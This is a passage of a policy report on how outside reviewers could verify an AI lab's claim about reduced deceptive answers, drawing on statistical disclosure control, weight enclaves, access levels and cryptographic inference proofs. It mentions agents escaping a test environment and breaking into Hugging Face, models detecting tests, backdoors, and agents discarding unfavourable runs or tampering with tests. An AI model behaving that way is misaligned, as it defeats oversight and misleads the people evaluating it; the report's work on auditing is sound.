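Most economists need only a room with a few statistical programs, but AI reviewers may need much more computing power. Suppose each of the 4,000 experiments used eight specialised chips for ten hours, and the reviewers want to repeat 1% of them. Those 40 experiments would need 3,200 chip-hours, which would take nearly 17 days nonstop on a system with only eight chips.

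Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much computing helps with several audit tasks. For one task, they trained small neural networks to detect lies in the answers of four large language models. More computing continued to help the detectors on kinds of lies absent from their training. The study measured computing by the size of the detector, which had at most 30,000 adjustable numbers. It therefore left out the computing needed to run the large model itself, which would probably be much greater in a real review.

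Goyal and colleagues also describe an investigation with very few resources. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had a secure workspace but could not question the main model involved in the break-in.

One solution is to separate the room from the computers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes keeping the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network where people can run, retrain and study a model without taking it out. People can send in code and questions, but the enclave limits how much data can come out. For example, if a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and the enclave releases one gigabyte a day, copying the model out would take almost three years.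 The reviewers could sit in a small room elsewhere and still use the lab's chips. But the enclave runs only authorised software, so someone would have to approve each new tool the reviewers wrote.

Unlike census data, an AI lab's models also keep changing. Reviewers can use isolated copies to check a claim about two particular models, but not to find out whether the lab's agents are still discarding unfavourable runs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a lab is using a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on the procedures and norms around the model. Reviewers could learn little about these risks from a sealed room. Anthropic has given METR's staff company equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees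 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Isolation might also distort the results. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at an event worried about models that detect a test and change their behaviour. A model that receives only questions about deception may easily detect the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure environments in which auditors can simulate realistic traffic, which would at least let reviewers hide their questions among ordinary requests.

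Without an AI assistant, one person would need 1,000 hours, or 25 full working weeks, to read all 4,000 logs at 15 minutes each. An assistant could do a first pass much faster, but most of the best ones run on the servers of another AI company, often a competitor of the lab. The lab could offer its own model, though the reviewers would then depend on the lab's product to find the lab's mistakes. A better option may be a model with publicly available weights, which staff could load onto the isolated system after checking the files for malicious code. That would mean dropping ONS's ban on bringing in models. The reviewers should still read a random sample of logs themselves to see what the assistant misses.

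### What reviewers remember

Nobody can memorise 50,000 wage records, but much of the value of an AI lab's know-how can lie in a few facts that are easy to remember. If the method the agents found through 4,000 experiments is mainly one unusual training setting, a reviewer could describe it in a sentence, and a competitor who heard it could skip most of the search. A locked-down laptop or a limit on outgoing data would not stop a reviewer from remembering the setting and telling someone.

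AI labs worry about disclosing this kind of information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing the evidence kept it from the public, but METR's reviewers had already seen it and could still remember it.

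Accidental disclosure is probably a bigger danger than deliberate theft. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several labs could inadvertently pass on know-how. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a newsletter piece critical of METR, quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with lab staff. In that setting, the American rule against discussing uncleared results would be sensible but hard to follow. Even showing surprise at a competitor's question could reveal something.

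Still, the extra risk may be modest. If 200 employees already know the training setting, six reviewers increase the number of people who could leak it by 3%. Employees also change jobs and take what they know with them. And a remembered sentence may omit details that a competitor would need to make the method work. But a reviewer might visit a competitor the following month, while an employee would have to resign first.

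One way to reduce the risk is a cooling-off period, during which reviewers may not work for a competing lab. The main drawback is that reviewers would be harder to recruit. If a six-week review ruled out such jobs for a year, a professor with a permanent post might accept, but a young engineer who hoped to join a lab would give up a year's salary there for six weeks of work. The lab could pay reviewers during the year, but that would make them financially dependent on the company they had just reviewed, which Anthropic itself says evaluators should not be. Enforcement would also be uncertain, because California, where several leading labs are based, voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job with a competitor.

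The bar could instead apply to the evaluator as an organisation. RUSI includes non-compete clauses among its controls against capability reconstruction. A broad clause could prevent an evaluator from reviewing two competing labs, and there may be too few qualified evaluators for each lab to have its own. Each evaluator would also depend on a single lab for this work and could no longer compare one lab's practices with another's. Using a separate team for each lab would avoid some of these problems, but the evaluator would need more staff, and the teams could not discuss their work with each other.

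Need-to-know access limits how much confidential information each reviewer can remember. Three people could test the two models without learning how the lab trained them, while a fourth read the training method. That would make recruitment easier, because most of the team would learn little that a competitor wanted. But no colleague could check the fourth reviewer's reasoning, and the others could miss connections. For instance, someone who noticed that the new model often refused to answer could not look in the logs to find out why.

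A reasonable compromise would be to let only two reviewers see the training method, so that they could check each other's work. Only those two would then have a cooling-off period, of perhaps six months. The access records would show whether anyone else had opened the files. It should be easier to find two people who can accept that restriction than a whole team.

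## Limiting what reviewers can see

Need-to-know rules determine which reviewers may open a file, and the "safe data" part of the Five Safes determines how much detail it contains. The custodian looks for the least revealing version of the data that still answers the research question. A study of regional pay, for instance, needs each worker's region and salary but no names, street addresses or exact birthdays. Bailie and Gong add that it matters whether the records cover everyone or only a sample, whether they come from several linked databases, and how likely a researcher is to recognise someone by chance.

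### Reducing the detail in records

Custodians can delete names or replace them with codes. They can also use broader categories, for example by recording a 47-year-old vet in a small town as an animal health worker aged 45 to 49 in a region of two million people.

Another method is to release only a sample. If a full census file contains just one 47-year-old vet in a county, a neighbour who knows her can be certain which record is hers. In a 5% sample, she will probably not appear, and if one record does match, the neighbour can't tell from the sample alone whether it is hers or belongs to another vet of the same age. The US Census Bureau publishes 1% and 5% samples drawn from its American Community Survey.

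Custodians can also add noise, which means changing figures by small random amounts. Suppose a custodian changes each of 10,000 salaries by a random amount of up to £2,000 in either direction. No single salary is then reliable, but the errors largely cancel out, so the average typically moves by only about £12. For a group of 25 people it would typically move by about £230, so noise does the most harm to research on small groups. Coarser categories can also limit research. For example, a file with five-year age bands can't show what people do in the month they reach pension age.

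### Running code on records that researchers never see

Some custodians keep the detail in their records and let researchers write programs to analyse them without seeing them. One way to do this is with synthetic data, artificial records that the custodian generates to resemble the real ones. The researcher develops an analysis on the synthetic data and sends the code to the custodian, who runs it on the real records through a validation server and returns the results.

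Bailie and Gong's example is the SIPP Synthetic Beta, a set of artificial records. The Census Bureau built it from nine panels of the Survey of Income and Program Participation, covering 1984 to 2008, and from earnings records held by the tax and social security authorities. If the Bureau judged the analysis appropriate and feasible, an economist studying how losing a job affects later earnings could write and debug a program on the artificial records and then submit it. The Bureau would run the program on the confidential version, called the Gold Standard File, and review the results about as strictly as those from a research data centre.

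The second run is necessary because artificial records reproduce only the patterns their designers captured. If the designers missed a link between job loss and later earnings, the artificial records might show no effect where the real ones show a large one.

Because users handle only artificial records, the custodian can relax some of its other controls. Bailie and Gong rate the custodian's control over people and settings as only medium in this design. Researchers used the artificial records through a Cornell University server until the server shut down on 30 September 2022.

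OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, applies the same idea to the family doctors' records of more than 58 million people in England. Researchers check their code for errors by running it on dummy data. The code then runs on the servers of the companies that already hold the records, so the records don't have to move.

Only developers at those companies can see the raw records. A few OpenSAFELY staff can see versions with coded identifiers, including the extracts prepared for each study. Researchers see only aggregated results, which two people check independently before they leave the system. Researchers also have to build their studies from a set list of variables, so they can't send any query they like.

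OpenSAFELY publishes a log of all the analysis code that runs on patient records, and it publishes the code itself within a year. An outsider can therefore find out whether a team with approval to study vaccines also looked at something else.

### How deeply reviewers can look into a model

An AI lab's closest equivalent to a control on detail is a limit on how deeply reviewers can look. With the least access, reviewers can only send the model questions and read its answers. With more access, they can also see internal signals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word, and read some of the lab's logs. With the most access, they can study the weights and the details of training.

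In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) surveyed published papers and interviewed AI researchers to find the minimum access that different kinds of safety research needed. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models. Others could not explain their results because they knew too little about a model's design or training. At the time, researchers could run many tests of behaviour just by sending a model questions, preferably after some extra training of the model for the task. Research on how a model works often required reading and changing its internals.

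Bucknall and Trager recommended that labs offer researchers a service with several features that ordinary customers lacked. Two of these features would be essential for checking a claim about particular models. Researchers should know which model they are using and be able to keep using it after the lab releases a newer one.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before it. The table lists the main elements.

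| Level | Access to the model | Information from the lab | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | The standing instructions given to the model, broad topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Extra training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities | Tools and settings used in deployment, a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 working days |
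| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal calculations, extra training towards any goal the evaluator sets | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the EU's code of practice and call AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading labs. They found no case in public information of outside evaluators using AL3's full view of a closed model's internals. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, compared with the 20 working days in the table.

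Word probabilities show why deeper access can be worth the risk. Suppose a test question requires a yes or a no, and the model gives the deceptive answer 4% of the time. If a reviewer can only read the answers, an estimate from 100 queries would typically be off by about two percentage points, and reducing the error to 0.2 points would take nearly 10,000 queries. With access to the probabilities, the reviewer can read off the 4% from a single query. But these probabilities can also help an outsider work out the model's size and parts of its design, which the lab may want to keep secret.

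More information does not always make up for less access. Charnock and colleagues point out that some flaws, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour), are very hard to find by asking questions, even with the full training data.

For the lab that claims to have cut deceptive answers from 12% to 4%, AL1 would let reviewers repeat the test, reword the questions and notice that the new model often refuses to answer. AL2 would let them check whether a little extra training brings the deception back. AL3 would let them look for signs inside the model that it recognises the test. However, none of the three levels lists the code and logs from the 4,000 training experiments. The levels are for finding out what a model can do, but the reviewers also want to know whether the lab's research was sound.

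### Why a lab can't anonymise its logs

The lab could delete the names of staff and customers from the agents' transcripts, just as a statistical agency would. Hiding the training method is much harder, because reviewers need the same detail to judge the claim that a competitor would need to copy the method. If the lab replaced the name of its unusual training setting with a code such as "setting A", reviewers could still count how many runs used it, but they could not tell whether it was a legitimate method or, say, an option that added the test questions to the training data. Coarser categories have a similar problem, because a log that gives the setting only as "low" or "high" could hide that the method works at just one exact value.

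Sampling is more useful. By reading the logs of 400 of the 4,000 runs, chosen at random, reviewers could estimate fairly well how often the agents discarded unfavourable runs, while seeing a tenth of the lab's secrets or perhaps less. But they could easily miss something rare. If the agents tampered with the test in five runs, the sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. The reviewers should draw the sample themselves, since the lab could otherwise leave out the runs that worried it.

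Adding noise cannot usefully protect the model itself. Random changes to the weights large enough to hide anything would produce a different model, whose answers would be poor evidence about the original.

### Sending test code to the lab

Remote execution suits the review of AI lab research better than any of these methods. Reviewers could develop their tests on a model with publicly available weights and on invented logs in the lab's format. They would then send the code to the lab, which would run it on the real models and logs. The weights would stay on the lab's servers, and reviewers wouldn't have to travel to a sealed room.

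The lab would have to return more than totals, though. Reviewers who received only the 4% figure would not find out that refusals accounted for the improvement. They would need to read the individual answers, which usually reveal far less about the training method than the logs do.

Reviewers have secrets too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs privacy for both sides, and that people have particularly overlooked the evaluator's. A public log like OpenSAFELY's would therefore need a delay, so that labs could not train their models on the test questions. The reviewers could publish a digital fingerprint of each test on the day they send it, and the test itself some months later. Anyone could then confirm that the reviewers had not quietly changed a test or dropped one whose result they disliked.

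A bigger difficulty is that the lab runs the code. An economist who sends a program to the Census Bureau trusts the Bureau to run it on the Gold Standard File and return the true result. This is reasonable because the Bureau seldom has much to gain from one answer about job losses over another. Bailie and Gong note that the Five Safes is a self-assessment, which takes the custodian's role as given.

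A lab under review has a lot to gain from a good result. It could run the tests on a more honest model, or edit 80 of the 1,000 answers so that a true rate of 12% looked like 4%. It could also run the wrong model by accident. In each case, the reviewers would receive 1,000 plausible answers and could not tell that anything was wrong.

### Proving which model answered

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a possible solution called FlashProve. The company built this prototype with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and released it in November 2026. The lab first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights. With each reply it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a file that reveals nothing about the weights but lets anyone check that they produced the reply.

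Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best zero-knowledge methods at thousands of times slower than running a model normally. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the chip time of a normal run. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion adjustable numbers. The only earlier proof for that model had taken 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

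*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip, can prove about 110 tokens a second, and an ordinary processor can check one proof in about 17 seconds.

At those speeds, proofs for the test on deceptive answers would be practical. The reviewers need 1,000 answers from each of two models. One request is limited to 1,024 tokens, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). If each question and its answer together reached that limit, one chip would need a little over five hours to prove all 2,000 answers, and one computer about nine and a half hours to check the proofs. The leading labs' models may well be larger and slower to prove than Maverick. The length limit is a more serious restriction,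 because an agent's transcript of a long task can be hundreds of times longer.

Reviewers could save most of that work by waiting until they have all the answers and then asking for proof of a random sample. Suppose the lab had edited 80 of the 1,000 answers from the new model, and the reviewers picked 50 at random. The chance that all 50 would be genuine is about 1.5%. This works only if the proof would expose an edited answer as well as a different model.

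### Retries, small edits and special models

Models usually pick each word partly at random, using probabilities that the weights produce. If a proof covers the probabilities but not the picking, the lab can still choose words that suit it. *Sable* (2026), which presents another proof system, therefore sets the stricter goal of having the lab prove that the reply follows from the committed weights, the prompt and a random seed (a number that fixes all the random choices) that the lab did not select.

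A lab could also ask the model the same question repeatedly until it liked the answer. Suppose the model has a 12% chance of deceiving on each attempt at any question. If the lab made up to three attempts and returned the first honest answer, the measured rate of deception would fall to about 0.2%, even though every reply came from the right model. Reviewers can prevent this by sending a seed with each question.

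Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, raises a different objection. FlashProve proves the behaviour of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while labs serve their models with arithmetic that rounds fractions. The two versions can produce different outputs in long texts or where two words are almost equally likely. A lab could run the reviewers' tests on the whole-number version, but the result would apply to a slightly different model from the one customers use.

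Song's own system instead checks random parts of the calculation that the lab's servers performed. It also covers hidden instructions, which matter here because a lab could improve its score by secretly telling the model to be honest. At the default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. Lowering this tolerance from 50% to 10% multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

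That slack may be acceptable for the customers Song has in mind, who fear that a provider will save money by running a cheaper model. But a lab under review would be willing to run the full calculation and then change "I ran the test" to "I did not run the test", and Song explicitly excludes such small edits from the guarantee. A complete proof of a few dozen answers would therefore be more useful for reviewing a lab than a loose check on every answer.

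Reviewers also need to know that the lab committed to the right model. If it commits to an unusually cautious model built for the review, every proof will be valid but none will support the lab's claim. The lab should publish commitments for both models when it publishes its claim, before anyone asks to check it. If it says that customers use the new model, it should also supply proofs for some ordinary replies to customers. Reviewers could collect these replies through accounts the lab does not know about.

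The proof software also needs checking. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's warning that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code might not match exactly. The code is public, so reviewers of Anthropic's own models could have an independent person check it first.

Simpler options exist when the lab is willing to share more. Reviewers who run the models themselves in a controlled room only need to check the fingerprint of the weights. Reviewers could also use a secure enclave like the one in OpenMined's trial, though Song points out that everyone must then trust the chip's manufacturer. Charnock and colleagues add that such enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Proofs are most useful when reviewers work remotely and trust neither the lab nor its hardware.

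Even flawless proofs for all 2,000 answers would cover only the test. To find out why deceptive answers fell from 120 to 40, reviewers would have to trace how the agents produced the new model.

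## Checking statistical results before release

Output checkers decide whether results may leave the secure setting. They rely on statistical disclosure control because a reader can sometimes work out one firm's sales by subtraction, even from a table without names.

### How a table can reveal a secret

Small groups are the most obvious risk. If a table gives the average income of the only two dentists in a town, each can work out what the other earns. ONS therefore checks counts against a threshold of 10. According to the Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026), ONS chose 10 because it is high enough to protect a wide range of datasets and easy for staff to check. The owner of a dataset can ask for a higher or lower threshold. For its data linked to university records, the Department has researchers round every count of people to the nearest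 five instead of using the threshold.

Hiding a small count does not protect it if readers can work it out from the other figures. Suppose three districts have 40, 25 and 4 pupils in some category, and a researcher hides the 4 but publishes the total of 69. Readers can subtract 40 and 25 from 69 to get 4. The Department requires the researcher to publish a total of 65 instead. For data on children in care, researchers may have to hide the next smallest figure as well. Readers who saw the true total could then work out only that the two hidden figures add up to 29.

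Subtracting one table from another can also reveal a confidential figure, a problem checkers call differencing. Suppose one table gives the combined turnover of 25 firms as £310 million. A later version leaves out a firm that has moved its headquarters abroad, and gives £190 million for the other 24. Both counts are well above the threshold, but anyone who knows which firm moved can work out that its turnover was £120 million. This is hard to catch because the tables may appear months apart, and each looks safe to a checker who hasn't seen the other.

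A large group's total can also be unsafe to release if one member accounts for most of it. Suppose 12 firms have a combined turnover of £200 million. Firm A has £150 million, Firm B has £40 million, and the other ten share £10 million. Firm B can subtract its own turnover from the total and conclude that Firm A has at most £160 million, which is less than 7% above the true figure.

A common test for this problem is the p% rule. The handbook of the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers defines a total as disclosive if the second-largest contributor can use it to estimate the largest contribution to within p per cent. Let T be the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second-largest. The total fails if:

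T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the combined turnover of the smaller firms, 200 − 150 − 40, or £10 million. Firm B can't work out Firm A's exact turnover only because it doesn't know this amount. With p set at 10, the right side is 10% of £150 million, or £15 million. Because the left side is smaller, the total fails a 10% rule, even though the group has 12 firms and passes the threshold of 10.

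The handbook also describes the (n,k) rule, under which a total fails if its n largest contributors account for more than k per cent of it. If n were 2 and k were 90, the same total would fail because Firms A and B account for 95% of it. Green and colleagues say some data services leave out dominance rules because the organisations that supply their data don't ask for them.

The Census Bureau keeps some of the numbers in its rules secret and treats revealing them as a disclosure. The handbook doesn't give a reason, but it may be that a firm that knew the numbers could estimate a rival's turnover more closely. In another industry, for example, the total might be £200 million and the second-largest firm's turnover £40 million. That firm can work out from the published total that its biggest rival has at most £160 million. If it also knows that the total passed a 10% rule, it knows that the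 smaller firms together have at least a tenth of the rival's turnover, which lowers the rival's maximum to about £145 million.

Writing a separate rule for every statistic would be impractical. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme that sorts statistics into 14 groups, mostly by shared risks. Counts, averages, medians and maximums are classed as "unsafe", meaning that someone has to check them each time. Releasing the maximum salary in a firm, for example, would reveal one person's salary.

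Correlations and regression coefficients, which describe how one thing changes with another, are normally "safe" to release unless a model has almost as many coefficients as records. A model with 12 coefficients can usually reproduce the figures of 12 firms exactly, so publishing it could amount to publishing the data. Custodians typically require at least ten more records than coefficients.

### Strict rules and justified exceptions

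The risk of releasing a figure often depends on what it describes. If a table shows that nobody in a district earns more than £30,000, readers learn something about every resident's income. But a table showing no cases of ovarian cancer among people born without ovaries reveals nothing new. A rule that treated all zeros alike would have to block both tables or release both.

Most secure environments in the UK therefore use principles-based checking, in which the rules are a starting point and a researcher can ask for an exception. According to Preen and colleagues, the researcher has to show that the result doesn't reveal confidential information, that it is important, and that there is a good reason to treat it as exceptional. The checker makes the final decision. In the ONS service, the data owner must also approve the release of any count below the threshold.

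For example, a medical researcher might want to release a table showing that seven patients in the whole country recovered after taking a new drug. The table gives no ages, places or dates, so it would be very hard to identify the patients, and the number is the study's main finding. A checker could reasonably approve this table but might refuse one that split the same patients by county.

People usually defend strict rules as cheaper, because staff can apply them without much training or negotiation. Green and colleagues reply that services with strict rules make informal exceptions anyway, so they still need trained staff. These exceptions may also be unfair, because nobody has stated the grounds for them. Under principles-based checking, however, checkers have an incentive to be too cautious, probably because people will blame them for a leak but seldom for withholding a useful table.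 Green and colleagues suggest that managers make clear that they will support their checkers' decisions.

Strict rules make more sense when software checks results without human review. DataSHIELD, a set of programs for analysing health and other sensitive data, lets researchers run a restricted list of commands on records they never see, and applies its limits automatically. Preen and colleagues note that some of these limits differ from standard practice. For instance, DataSHIELD allows minimum and maximum values, which human checkers would normally refuse.

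### How ONS and the Census Bureau check results

Two people at ONS independently review every output by hand, according to *SOAR* by DARE UK, a programme that develops shared tools for secure research environments. Until 2024, ONS had three levels of clearance, with stricter checks for results that researchers wanted to use more widely. ADR UK reports that ONS replaced these with a single level because it was receiving more requests and they had become more complex. Researchers can now keep cleared results indefinitely and share them within the terms of their project.

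Green and colleagues recommend a slightly different arrangement, in which the second checker looks only at results that the first has approved. This saves time, though the second checker may trust the first too much. They also recommend checking only the statistics and not whole papers, because much of a paper's text has nothing to do with confidentiality. They warn services against promising a slow turnaround just to be safe, because checks then tend to take as long as promised.

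The US centres ask researchers to do more of the preparation. Each request must contain the results, a memo explaining them and a set of supporting statistics. For a table about firms, these statistics give the number of firms and business sites behind every figure, and show whether a few firms dominate it. Researchers therefore have to keep the firms' identification codes in their datasets even if the analysis doesn't use them.

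Researchers must also report any "implicit samples", the groups that a reader could isolate by comparing results. A researcher who submitted the turnover of 25 firms and then of 24 of them would have to declare an implicit sample of one. The Bureau keeps a running total of the output from each sample and sends large amounts to its Disclosure Review Board, so splitting a big request into several small ones doesn't avoid this review.

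Estimates for small areas take even longer to review. If an area has fewer people than the least populous state, the Bureau often requires researchers to add noise to the estimates. Its officers design the method for each case, and the board has to approve it. Even a typical request takes at least six weeks, and the Bureau will not speed up a review for a conference.

Researchers who need results quickly can use a faster procedure, in which the Bureau releases only the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant. An economist could then tell a conference that a higher minimum wage was associated with fewer jobs, but not how many fewer. The economist could also change the sample later, because the Bureau has released no exact figures that someone could compare with the final ones.

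### Semi-automated checking

In *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, Smith, Albashir and colleagues call manual checking a major bottleneck in research on confidential data. Their SACRO project developed free software that runs the routine checks while the researcher works. It builds on guidance such as *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, which gives rules for each class of statistics and advice on judging exceptions.

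To submit a table, a researcher adds the prefix "acro" to the command that made it and runs it again. The software makes the table, tests it against the custodian's limits, and marks it as a pass, a fail or a case for review. The researcher can tell the software to hide or round risky figures, or write a request for an exception. A human checker then sees the table, the test results and the researcher's reasons on one screen.

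The software has one clear advantage over a person because it runs while the table is being made, so it can use the underlying records and doesn't depend on the researcher to supply the right counts. It could immediately detect that Firm A dominates the group of 12. But it tests each table separately, so it would miss that the totals for 25 and 24 firms together reveal the turnover of the firm that moved. Preen and colleagues explain that custodians' rules for comparing tables are often unclear, and that the software would have to find all earlier outputs. They therefore treat a pass as a minimum standard and leave the decision to a person.

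ONS tested the software in its Secure Research Service through SOAR, a 14-month project that began in March 2025 with £46,760 of funding. ONS wanted to know whether researchers could use the tool remotely, how well it found risks compared with manual checking, and whether ONS could adopt it for everyday work. An early update, DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer*, reports that the Python version worked inside the service, but the versions for the statistical programs Stata and R had compatibility problems. Three outside organisations had agreed to test the tools.

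DARE UK's page on the completed project describes "valuable insights" but doesn't give the number of risks the tool caught or the time it saved. Before a webinar about SOAR and similar projects on 30 July 2026, DARE UK promised a summary of lessons. The published accounts show that part of the software can run in a large research data centre, but not whether it finds more problems than the ONS checkers do.

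### Why a trained model is hard to clear

Some researchers want to take trained machine-learning models out of the secure environment, as well as tables. A hospital might train a model on confidential patient records to predict which new patients need a scan. Doctors can use the model only if it can leave the environment. But the file consists mostly of weights, and a checker can't tell by reading them whether they contain anything confidential.

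A trained model may be unsafe to release because it has memorised some of the records. If only one patient in the data had a certain combination of illnesses, the model may have learnt what happened to that patient instead of a general pattern. Someone who knows the patient had those illnesses could enter them and get the patient's outcome. The risk is more direct with some methods. A "nearest neighbour" model predicts by comparing each new case with stored examples, so the model file may contain the patients' records themselves.

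*Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 14 British and 6 foreign secure environments. None had a mature process for clearing models for release, and they relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate. Researchers have since produced guidelines and testing tools. By 2024, according to Green and colleagues, specialists largely agreed on which models were definitely safe or definitely unsafe, but most models were likely to fall in between.

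The risk also depends on how people will access the model. If it stays on a controlled server, the custodian can limit the number of questions and watch for suspicious ones. If anyone can download it, an attacker can ask it millions of questions in private. UK Biobank (2026), which holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, sees a reasonable prospect that people could prompt a model trained on its records to reproduce them. The ONS ban on taking out model files avoids this problem but blocks some useful research.

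Reviewers of an AI lab could face the same difficulty with their own tools. Suppose they train a small lie detector on the lab's private transcripts and want to use it in their next review. The detector might have memorised parts of the transcripts, so it would be safer to leave it on the lab's system and take out only its scores.

### What checkers do not judge

Output checkers do not judge whether the research is correct. If an economist accidentally swapped two columns and concluded that training courses make workers poorer, the checkers would still release the result, as long as every figure covered enough people and no firm dominated a total. The Census Bureau requires every paper to carry a disclaimer stating that the bureau has reviewed the work for proper access, use and protection of the data. The views are the authors' own, and the results are not official statistics.

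Some people in data services would like checkers to look at quality too. They argue that careless statistics may be a sign of careless data handling, and that junior researchers would benefit from the advice. Green and colleagues disagree, because checking quality takes extra time and different skills, and anecdotal evidence suggests that researchers take less care if they think someone else will find their mistakes. A checker who notices an error can mention it, but the researcher decides what to publish.

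Keeping the two jobs apart also protects researchers from interference. Government departments can be sensitive about results, and some organisations that supply data ask to see findings before release. Green and colleagues advise services to find out exactly what these organisations want to check, and whether they can refuse a release or only comment on it. A department that could block "poor quality" research might be tempted to find fault mainly with studies that criticised its policies.

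The same separation would be useful at an AI lab. A lab could ask reviewers to leave out a confidential training setting without having any say over their conclusions. But readers would have to understand that clearance is not an endorsement. If the reviewers had miscounted the deceptive answers, a confidentiality check would not find the mistake, so someone else would have to check the analysis.

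### How often checking fails

Nobody seems to have published a reliable error rate for output checking. Green and colleagues say services could count the problems that one checker misses and another catches, but they give no figures. They consider the risk from genuine research outputs low and say there is little evidence so far that a breach would do great harm. But they report good evidence that researchers make mistakes in protecting their own results, which is the main reason to have checkers.

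ONS could estimate its error rate by comparing its two independent reviews. Suppose Checker A finds 40 real problems in a year's outputs, Checker B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. Checker B caught 24 of Checker A's 40, or 60%. If Checker B also catches 60% of problems in general, Checker B's 30 imply a total of about 50. The two checkers found 46 between them, so both missed about four. The true number missed would probably be higher, because both are likely to miss the same difficult cases. The method wouldn't work if Checker B saw only what Checker A had approved, since their lists would never overlap.

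According to UK Biobank's official report, its research platform had no output checking, manual or automated, at the time of an incident that came to light in April. This contradicts *What Is the Five Safes Framework in Research Data?* by Lifebit, a company that promotes automated checking. Lifebit dates the incident to "May 2026" and cites it as evidence that manual review is the framework's weakest link.

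On 14 April, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer records about individual participants, without names. It traced the listings to research projects at Chinese hospitals. At two of the hospitals, the lead researchers said someone who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. UK Biobank could not independently verify these explanations. It believes nobody bought the data.

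The platform stopped researchers from downloading the original data files, but it let them download their own results. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the data and then exported it. Its rules prohibited this, but nobody inspected the files before export. A human checker would very probably have noticed a results file with a row for each participant.

In March, medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, had already publicly described the platform as "seemingly without output checking" in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026). *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026) says that UK Biobank had lagged behind best practice. Most of the UK's secure environments for health data do check outputs, and the vast majority of secure environments of all kinds rely on manual methods.

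The incident weakens the evidence from Green and colleagues that researchers don't smuggle data out in their results. People apparently did this at UK Biobank, although in two cases they may not have been approved researchers. AI labs could make the same mistake by blocking downloads of a model's weights but not checking the contents of results files. Someone could then save the weights under another name and take them out.

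UK Biobank estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It suspended access to the platform on 23 April. In *UKB-RAP*, its chief executive, Collins (2026), later announced that the platform would reopen gradually from September. Researchers would not be able to download results at first. Limited manual checking would start later in the year, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. In mid-September, researchers were still asking when they could resume work.

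### Why these rules would not protect a training method

The rules would work well for personal information in an AI lab's records. If reviewers read transcripts of customers' conversations, they could publish the number of customers who asked about each medical condition and hide any count below 10. But the rules would do little to protect the lab's knowledge of how to train models.

Suppose the 4,000 experiments in the running example tested 20 training settings, with 200 runs each. The reviewers want to publish a table of the average rate of deceptive answers for each setting. Every average covers 200 runs, far above the threshold of 10, and no single run dominates. A checker at ONS would have no reason to object, but competitors would learn from the table which setting to use and could skip most of the 4,000 experiments.

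Statistical disclosure control hides individual records so that researchers can publish the overall pattern. An AI lab needs to protect the pattern itself, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from any one run. Raising the minimum number of runs behind each reported figure from 10 to 100 therefore wouldn't help, and rounding the averages would help only if it hid the difference that the reviewers wanted to report.

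Differencing would still matter. Suppose one evaluator reports that deceptive answers fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points across all 20 settings. Another reports no average change across 19 of those settings, which it names. An average drop of 0.4 points across 20 settings adds up to 8 points, so the rate in the missing setting must have fallen by 8 points, which is the lab's entire improvement, from 12% to 4%. A reader couldn't work out this secret from either report alone, so whoever clears the second one would need to have read the first.

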